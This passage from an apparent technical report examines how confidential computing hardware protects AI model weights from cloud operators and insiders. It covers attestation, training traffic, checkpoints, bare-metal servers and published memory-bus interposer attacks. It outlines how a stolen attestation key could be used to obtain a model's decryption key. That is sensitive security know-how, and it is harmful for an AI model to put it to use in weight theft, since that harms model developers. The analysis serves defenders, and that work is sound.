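Attestation enforces these restrictions. Its measurements cover the kernel, the drivers, the start-up settings and the serving software. If the operator adds a login account or turns on crash dumps, the measurements change and the key service withholds the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* calls for the parties to test this before production by launching altered guests and confirming that they get no key. Even a guest with a different number of virtual processors should be refused. Testers also try remote login, the console, debugging and a QEMU memory dump, none of which should reveal model data.

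These restrictions make faults harder to fix. An engineer cannot log in to a server that hangs or look at its memory afterwards. GPU confidential mode also blocks access to the performance counters that profiling tools rely on. NVIDIA warns that if someone marks the GPU as not ready after attestation, the driver won't load until the whole virtual machine has been reset.

The operator may restart or replace the guest in an emergency, but this does not give the operator a login or the key. If a fault appears only under real load, the developer has to recreate those conditions on its own machines. Every fix requires a new image, new measurements and another approval, which could delay an urgent security patch.

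Flawed serving code is the hardest of these problems to solve. An attestation report can prove that the guest runs a particular version of the model server, but that version may have a flaw nobody has found. The operator is well placed to exploit such a flaw, because it can send the model any requests it likes and try again after every crash.

Restricting the guest's network connections would make it harder to get 70 gigabytes out. NVIDIA's template allows outgoing connections only to the key service, the storage for images and models, and NVIDIA's verification data. But it makes the operator and its security team responsible for these rules. The rules can stop an outside attacker, but an operator that wants the weights can change its own firewall. To restrict the operator too, the developer has to put the rules inside the measured image, and even these may fail once an attacker has administrator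 rights in the guest.

### Private Cloud Compute and Model Vault

The best-known services built on this hardware are meant to protect users' data rather than model weights. One is Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It originally ran only on Apple's servers, but on June 8, 2026, Apple announced that it would also run on Google Cloud, using models that Apple built with Google's Gemini technology.

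The system uses Intel TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company also includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base, rather than relying on confidential computing alone. Apple requires both to be open to inspection and free of administrator access. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Apple and Google developed open-source host software for this purpose.

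Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, at least two security chips or processors from independent vendors must support the attestation. A separate confidential VM, which takes no outside input, holds important keys. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

These measures probably also make it hard for Google's staff to copy the weights. But in its announcement, Apple makes promises only about user data and doesn't say who holds the key to the weights or under what conditions the guest gets it. NVIDIA likewise describes its part in the system as protecting users' data and conversations.

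Model Vault, a service from the Canadian AI company Cohere, gives each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes an encrypted tier that Cohere added in September 2026. The tier combines TDX or SEV-SNP with NVIDIA's confidential mode. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data. Intel's attestation service checks each guest against approved values. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't record or export data.

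According to Cohere, every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether a new check is made for each request or only when the guest starts. This affects whether a user can tell that the machine is still trustworthy when it receives a prompt. The check at the start matters more for protecting the weights, because the guest would get the key then.

Cohere owns the weights, and its cloud provider is the party that could steal them. The encrypted tier should keep the provider from reading guest or GPU memory. As with Apple, though, the public promise covers data rather than the weights, and the attestation report a user can check does not show how Cohere stores its weights or who can release the key.

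Some deployments aim to protect weights from the operator. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI, which use Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on companies' own premises, and the voice-AI company Deepgram, which works with the security company Fortanix.

In September 2026, another security company, OPAQUE, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for such arrangements. OPAQUE's chief platform officer described the goal as protecting "the model from the customer". The company says it ran the key exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, points out that the public demonstration uses made-up attestation evidence. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so passing them doesn't show that a real server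 is secure.

### What NVIDIA's architecture excludes

NVIDIA lists several threats that its architecture does not cover. Some of them concern only users' data:

| Threat | Are the weights at risk? | Is users' data at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies a malicious guest image | No, the developer already has them | Yes |
| The application logs prompts and answers | Not directly | Yes |
| The serving code has a flaw | Yes | Yes |
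| Someone takes over the attestation or key service | Yes | Yes |
| The host learns secrets from side effects such as timing | Mainly through stolen keys | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the hardware | Yes | Yes |

This list omits software attacks on the CPU's protections because SEV-SNP and TDX are supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor. AMD's SEV-SNP again failed to do so in September 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from the project that also published FABRICKED, presents a software-only attack in which critical SEV-SNP memory protections never take effect. A malicious hypervisor could then read and change a guest's memory or forge valid attestation reports. An operator could use either ability to get the weights without opening the server.

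Security also depends on the processor. NVIDIA's component list still includes AMD's Milan generation, and an operator can forge Milan's attestation reports with the method in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. NVIDIA's test server has newer EPYC 9555 processors. NVIDIA's template labels them Genoa, but they belong to the Zen 5 generation, so the developer can require ciphertext hiding.

### Attacks on the memory bus

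The exclusion of physical tampering is the most serious one for the weights, because NVIDIA's architecture allows the servers to be in the buyer's own building. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that this tampering can be cheap. They used interposers, small devices that sit between a memory module and its slot and can observe or alter the data passing through.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
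|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Extracted protected data on Intel SGX and broke AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Extracted an Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys that also work for TDX, and signing keys from an AMD guest |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Low, no figure given | Put a TDX guest into debug mode, forged TDX attestation and interfered with SEV-SNP guests |

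DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

The first two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, only affected older servers. Researchers at KU Leuven developed Battering RAM with British colleagues, and the university said that an attacker needs limited physical access to the server's motherboard. According to SecurityWeek, some of the same researchers had broken AMD's protections a year earlier with $10 of equipment. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, took up to 45 minutes to extract an attestation key, according to SC Media. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as genuine SGX hardware. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, said the devices for the two attacks cost $50 to $1,000.

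*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to current servers. The researchers report that they needed less than $1,000 and second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors even though ciphertext hiding was on, because that feature doesn't stop someone who taps the memory.

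All of these attacks exploit weaknesses in how servers encrypt memory. TEE.fail and WireTap rely on the same repetition in the ciphertext as Heracles. DDRop works because the processor has no way to check whether encrypted data is current. Its device stops some writes from reaching memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) says that someone can install its device in minutes. The device runs at the memory's full speed, while earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the attacker also needs control of the server. An operator already has that control, which TEE.fail also requires because the researchers had to modify the host's kernel.

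### How a stolen attestation key exposes the weights

The TEE.fail device monitors only one of a server's many memory channels, so it isn't a practical way to copy the weights. An attestation key is far more useful to a thief, because the operator can start an ordinary virtual machine, use the key to sign a report describing the machine as an approved confidential VM, and receive the decryption key for the weights. The operator already has the encrypted file, and decrypting the 70-gigabyte model at 5 gigabytes per second would take 14 seconds.

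The GPU's attestation doesn't prevent this. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from their own, and ran GPU jobs with no protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. They did this with two applications built on dstack, Phala's software for running containers in TDX guests, without breaking the GPU's firewall or extracting a key from the GPU.

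According to Intel's documentation, trust in a confidential GPU depends on the CPU's protected environment, which must verify the GPU and manage the data that passes between them. If the CPU's report is forged, nothing reliable links the GPU's report to the guest. The nonce doesn't provide that link, because it shows only that the GPU's report is recent, not that the GPU is in the same server.

AMD and Intel both consider physical attacks outside what their products are meant to prevent. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it does not plan to provide mitigations. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned and maintains its earlier position. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change how current processors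 encrypt memory.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. It notes that Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted this type of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a server in a well-guarded data centre. A hacker who breaks into the operator's network from abroad can't plug in a device, and a technician who does so risks being caught. But guarding the server that runs the model isn't enough, because a key extracted from one Intel machine can sign false reports for guests on any other machine. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to request the decryption key for a model that runs elsewhere. The attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service, but an intruder at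 the operator might obtain both.

The developer can block this route by releasing keys only to specific processors it knows are in secure locations. Chuang and colleagues recommend keeping a list of such processors or checking that the hardware is in a trusted cloud, and say that several projects have started to adopt these measures. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. Apple's hardware record and its second source of attestation should help in a similar way, because a stolen Intel key alone would not make an unlisted machine acceptable.

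A list of approved processors offers little protection when the buyer may be the attacker, because the approved server is in the buyer's own building, where the buyer's staff can open the case without anyone from the developer present. The buyer's statement that the server is secure adds nothing. OPAQUE's standard has the same limit, since no one can tell from a valid signature whether the processor or a thief made it.

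A developer that wants to serve such a buyer can put the server in a neutral data centre, or require a locked and monitored cage on the buyer's premises. Otherwise it has to rely on a contract, which was its only protection before confidential computing. Attestation still prevents the buyer's administrators from copying the weights with a few commands, but it offers little protection if management is willing to spend $1,000 and open the server.

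## Training across many machines, and confidential bare metal

A customer can serve a 70-billion-parameter model from one server and attest that server's CPU and GPUs before releasing the key. A large training run uses hundreds or thousands of servers, which exchange data at every step for weeks or months. Confidential mode protects what is inside each server, but training also sends weights and gradients between servers and writes checkpoints to storage.

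### What training sends between GPUs

In each training step, the GPUs work on different pieces of the training data and calculate gradients, which tell the optimizer how to change each weight. They then have to combine their results. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, describe three ways of dividing the work, which developers often combine:

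| Method | What each GPU holds | What GPUs send each other | What one exposed GPU reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model | Gradients | The whole model |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | A slice of the model | Slices of weights and gradients | Its own slice at first, and all the weights in the course of a step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Intermediate results | Those layers |

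Weights are easiest to steal over the network when training is sharded, because each GPU has to collect the slices of the model held by other GPUs before it can use them. Someone who records one complete round of this traffic for the 70-billion-parameter model has all 140 gigabytes of its weights.

Gradients are less convenient for a thief, but they also have to stay secret. A thief who has an early checkpoint, including the optimizer's running averages, can keep it up to date by recording the combined gradients of every later step and repeating the optimizer's calculations. At 2 bytes per parameter and one step every 10 seconds, this means capturing about 1.2 petabytes a day, so it would usually be easier to steal a later checkpoint.

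Large training jobs are harder to secure because every server has to pass attestation before it receives weights or keys. A job with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers to check, plus a replacement for each one that fails. If an attacker gets one false server accepted, perhaps with a forged attestation report, the training software will send it weights as part of normal operation. For Kubernetes, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires all GPUs in a server to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine. This prevents a server from being only partly protected, but the developer must still keep unprotected servers out of the job.

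### Checkpoints that stay in storage

A training job with 980 gigabytes of state, as in the earlier example, writes 47 terabytes a day if it saves a checkpoint every half hour. Keeping every checkpoint for four weeks would take 1.3 petabytes of storage. Developers usually delete most checkpoints but keep some so they can return to an earlier point if training goes wrong.

Every checkpoint contains a complete model, and one from the last days of training may be almost as good as the final version. Someone with access to the storage system or one of its backups can steal a checkpoint without access to a running server.

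The developer can protect checkpoints by encrypting them inside the confidential VM instead of relying on the operator's storage service to encrypt them. Until a checkpoint is encrypted, the copy staged in host memory depends on the CPU's encryption for protection.

The keys are harder to manage during training than for a model that only serves requests. Any server that might restart the job needs access to the key for the latest checkpoint, and the developer may need old keys months later. Using one key for the whole run would be simple, but a leak would expose every checkpoint the operator has stored. Using a separate key for each checkpoint limits the damage, and the developer can destroy a key once it no longer needs that checkpoint.

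### Which connections confidential mode encrypts

| Connection | Hopper, eight GPUs | Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Between GPUs over NVLink | Readable | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Between servers or racks over the network | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row matters most for large jobs, because the operator runs the network and can copy traffic passing through its switches. Training software usually sends this traffic unencrypted for speed, assuming the network is private. The customer therefore has to add encryption and keep the keys inside the confidential VMs.

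Confidential mode also removes the usual shortcut between GPUs and the network. With GPUDirect RDMA, a network card reads and writes GPU memory directly, without passing the data through host memory. In *GPUDirect RDMA in CC mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user cites NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 575, according to which this function is not available in confidential mode. Later drivers may have changed this, but without it the data has to take a longer route:

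1. The GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a staging buffer.
2. The guest's CPU decrypts it in private memory and encrypts it again for the network.
3. The network card sends it to the other server.
4. The CPU there decrypts it, encrypts it again for its own GPU and writes it to a staging buffer.
5. The receiving GPU fetches and decrypts it.

Suppose several servers, each with eight GPUs, train the 70-billion-parameter model. Each server has a full copy of the training state, and each of its GPUs handles an eighth of the gradients, or 17.5 gigabytes. With the usual method of combining gradients, each GPU sends almost twice that, about 35 gigabytes per step. This takes 0.7 seconds over a direct connection of 400 gigabits per second. In confidential mode, Yin and Wang measured 11 gigabytes per second over one connection between a B300 and its guest. At that speed, sending the same 35 gigabytes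 would take 3.2 seconds.

If a step normally takes 10 seconds, the extra 2.5 seconds would make it 25% longer, unless the GPUs can calculate while they wait. The example also assumes that the CPU can handle the traffic of all eight GPUs at full speed while re-encrypting it for the network, which may be optimistic. Lee and colleagues likewise expect the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck once a job spans several servers.

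TDISP, the standard meant to replace staging buffers, could also help here because it covers PCIe devices other than GPUs. A network card that supported it could exchange data with the guest's private memory. The card would then be part of the trusted computing base, and the customer would have to attest it too.

### What protection costs in training

Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California published the most detailed measurements of training. They studied data parallelism on two, four and eight GPUs inside one server. NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs in one guest, so the researchers wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs whenever data passed from one to another. They checked this code against NVIDIA's real confidential mode on a single H100. Training times differed by at most 16% for two image-recognition models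 and by 1.3% on average for language models.

The GPUs combined their gradients by "ring all-reduce". Each of n GPUs divides its gradients into n chunks. In the first phase, every GPU sends a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After n − 1 rounds, each GPU has the finished total for one chunk. Another n − 1 rounds distribute the totals to everyone. In every round, each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, so for each all-reduce it performs

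2 × 2(n − 1) = 4(n − 1)

cryptographic operations. Software also starts sending gradients before it has calculated all of them, so that communication and calculation overlap. This splits one training step into many all-reduces. GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, needed 142 per step, which on four GPUs makes 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 operations. ResNet-50, a much smaller image model, needed only five all-reduces, or 60 operations.

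The slowdowns were severe:

| Model | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 times as long | 3.3 times | – |
| GPT-2 Large | 16.8 times | 42.4 times | – |
| GPT-2 XL | – | 41.6 times | 81.8 times |
| Average of six models | – | 8.7 times | 16 times |

(The average for four GPUs appears to be a geometric mean, since an ordinary mean would be well above 8.7 if two of the six models took more than 41 times as long.)

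Lee and colleagues greatly sped up protected training by changing one setting, the size of the bundles in which gradients are sent. By default, the software sent GPT-2 XL's gradients in about 145 bundles of 44 megabytes. Raising the bundle size to 430 megabytes reduced this to nine transfers. Each took 1.6 times as long to encrypt and check, but total encryption time fell by 90%. Training then took 1.62 times as long as without protection on two GPUs, and 3.03 times as long on four. The paper also reports that the change made protected training on four GPUs 7.3 times faster. That would still leave it taking almost 6 times as long as unprotected training, which doesn't quite match the 3.03 figure.

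The results probably overstate the slowdown a large developer would see today. Limited memory meant the GPT-2 models processed only one example per GPU in each step, so there was little calculation relative to communication. Pure data parallelism also requires the whole model to fit on each GPU, which rules it out for the largest models. Fully sharded training of GPT-2 XL on two GPUs took only 21% longer with protection.

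The hardware has also improved. Their encryption code competed with training for the GPU's computing power, but Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic. These circuits work at or near the full speed of the link, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum.

Asad and Grunseid's measurements on four B200s suggest that encryption would make training roughly 5% slower at most, even with the default bundles. They found that it made large NVLink transfers up to 18% slower and added about 11 microseconds to a small one. In Lee and colleagues' test without protection, exchanging gradients took at most 2.6% of the time for GPT-2 XL, so an 18% slowdown would add less than 0.5%. On four GPUs, each of the 142 all-reduces involves six rounds, and 11 microseconds per round adds about 9 milliseconds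 to a step of at least 200 milliseconds. The estimate leaves out the extra time the CPU needs to submit work to the GPU, and it applies only within one server.

No one seems to have published comparable training measurements on Blackwell or Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation. NVIDIA's figure of up to 98% of normal speed is for inference. A developer would need to test its own training job, particularly the traffic between servers, before relying on the 2025 figures or the estimate above.

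### Protecting a whole rack

If more GPUs share encrypted NVLink connections, less traffic has to go through the CPU and the network. Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA describes the processors and the links between them as a single security domain. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every bus and is the first to provide confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. Each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second over NVLink, twice the rate of the previous generation.

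Even with the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200, a rack of 72 GPUs has about 13 terabytes. At 14 bytes per parameter, that can hold the training state of a model with more than 900 billion parameters, though gradients and other temporary data would lower that limit considerably. Frontier developers still use many racks because training on one would take far too long, and the traffic between racks leaves the protected domain.

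NVIDIA says the rack runs at close to the speed of an unprotected one, but gives no figures for training. Security also depends on who controls the switches. On B300 servers, Yin and Wang found that attestation did not cover the software that sets the routes between GPUs. A rack-scale system has more switches, with their own management controllers and operating system. NVIDIA lists signed measurements for its switch systems that cover the firmware in the switches and their controllers, and the start-up software. These measurements let a customer detect modified firmware, but genuine firmware can still be configured unsafely.

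Support for the previous generation of racks, Grace Blackwell NVL72, came later. Each rack combines 72 Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's own Grace CPUs, but the August 2025 paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur lists only Intel and AMD processors as suitable for confidential mode. In October 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing support to these racks and to two eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 processors, according to Sina's Chinese news article *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Google Cloud is extending its support to A4X Max, a machine type based on the GB300 version of the rack. The article doesn't specify whether the Grace Blackwell racks encrypt NVLink traffic across all 72 GPUs.

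NVIDIA's customer examples, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, involve running finished models, and none is a frontier-scale training run. However, developers rarely describe the security of their training clusters in detail, so a developer may have used these modes for such a run without announcing it.

### Confidential Bare Metal

On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which removes the operator's hypervisor. "Bare metal" means that the customer rents a whole physical server and installs its own operating system directly on it. The operator runs no software on the main processors. The developer of a frontier model can use such servers at a cloud company or in another firm's data centre and manage all the software itself. According to Sina, hardware isolation, attestation and access controls protect the model and data.

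Large AI companies already rented bare-metal servers before this. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, says frontier labs want predictable hardware and direct control of the firmware, and that some customers with sensitive inference workloads want attestation of the whole system and no extra software layers. The largest AI organisations also run their own cloud software and only need the machines. Lambda has a commercial interest in the product, but the needs it describes help explain why confidential VMs alone did not suit everyone.

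Bare metal changes what the operator can do as follows:

| Operator's access | On a bare-metal server | What can protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Live migration, memory snapshots, dumps and introspection by the hypervisor | Gone | The operator has no hypervisor |
| Moving memory to disk | Only the customer's system can do it | The customer's settings |
| GPU checkpoints from outside a container | Only the customer's administrators can make them | The customer's access rules |
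| Management controller | Remains | Attestation, locked settings and erasure of memory at restart |
| Firmware | The operator may still be able to install it | Signatures and attestation |
| Network and storage | Remain | Encryption by the customer's software |
| Physical access | Remains | Locks, guards and memory encryption |

On confidential bare metal, the operator has no hypervisor with which to run a memory dump, whereas in a confidential VM it can run one but gets ciphertext at most. Bare metal also removes the guest-migration functions in which researchers found flaws, provided the customer doesn't install its own hypervisor.

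However, the customer's own administrators gain the access that the operator has lost. NVIDIA treats the infrastructure's owner as untrusted but trusts the customer's host software and administrators. Anyone with full rights on the server, or an intruder who steals their credentials, can read its memory or trigger a crash dump that contains weights. A confidential VM can shield the model from the host's administrators, even if they work for the developer. A developer more worried about its own staff than about its cloud provider may therefore prefer confidential VMs.

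#### Management controllers and firmware

The management controller is probably the operator's most useful remaining tool. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it has its own network connection, through which a technician can use the server as if sitting in front of it, switch off the power, and update firmware. Confidential mode restricts the controller's access to the GPU, but not to the rest of the server.

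An operator could use it to restart the machine with its own software. The restart would stop the customer's job and erase GPU memory. Main memory can keep its contents for a short time, so the server should also erase it or encrypt it with a key that changes at every restart. The operator's software should fail attestation and so receive no keys to the stored weights.

Management controllers also have vulnerabilities. NVIDIA reports that its security researchers found 18 and developed nine working exploits. An attacker who reaches a controller can change the start-up settings or install firmware, in some cases while the server is switched off. Customers have to rely on the operator to keep controllers on a separate, restricted network and update them promptly.

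Altered firmware is difficult to detect from the operating system because it starts first and can control what information the system receives. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports that NVIDIA and Eclypsium, a security company that sells tools for this problem, demonstrated how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. The demonstration concerned interference with a model rather than theft of weights, but firmware with that much control of a server could also threaten the weights.

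Bare metal adds a risk from earlier customers, who had full control of the same machine and may have tried to leave something behind in its firmware. For GPUs, Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA blocks permanent administrative changes by software on the server. The other components also need checking, and attestation helps only if it covers all of them. Even then, a report with the correct firmware version doesn't show whether a technician is logged in to the management controller.

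#### The network and physical access

The operator still runs the network between servers, so it can copy or redirect training traffic and see when each machine communicates. It can read any weights that cross the network unencrypted, even without a hypervisor. As with confidential VMs, the customer has to encrypt that traffic and the checkpoints. The operator can also disconnect the server at any time.

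The operator also still has physical access to the server, but bare metal should make some memory-bus attacks harder. TEE.fail and DDRop need control of the server's software as well as physical access, so on bare metal the operator would first have to get its own software onto the customer's machine, perhaps through the management controller or a firmware flaw.

#### Who plans to offer it

Sina reports that Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing in general, and Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo will sell certified servers for it. This support doesn't necessarily mean customers can already rent a confidential bare-metal cluster for training. The product is also new, so there has been little time for the kind of outside review that found the flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX.

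### TPUs, Trainium and AMD accelerators

Less public information exists about equivalent protection on other companies' AI chips. Google announced in November 2025 that its Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on TPUs inside protected environments, which it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. Google built that service to protect its users' data, and a developer who rents TPUs may not be able to keep weights from Google in the same way.

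Amazon's Trainium chips run in servers based on Nitro, Amazon's combination of a small hypervisor and separate control hardware. Amazon says Nitro gives its staff no way to log in to a host or read a customer's memory. If so, Nitro protects weights from most insiders. The customer still has to trust Amazon's design, because Amazon makes the hypervisor and the hardware that enforces the restriction.

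AMD's SEV-SNP protects main memory but not, by itself, the memory of an AMD accelerator. VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA's rack with Helios, AMD's AI rack, and says AMD prioritizes open standards for the connections between chips. The article doesn't mention encryption or attestation for Helios. Developers considering these racks should ask AMD which links are encrypted and what an attestation report would cover.

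These differences matter even to a developer that trains only on well-protected NVIDIA racks, because it may later serve the same model on other chips. elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre on which the developer deploys them.
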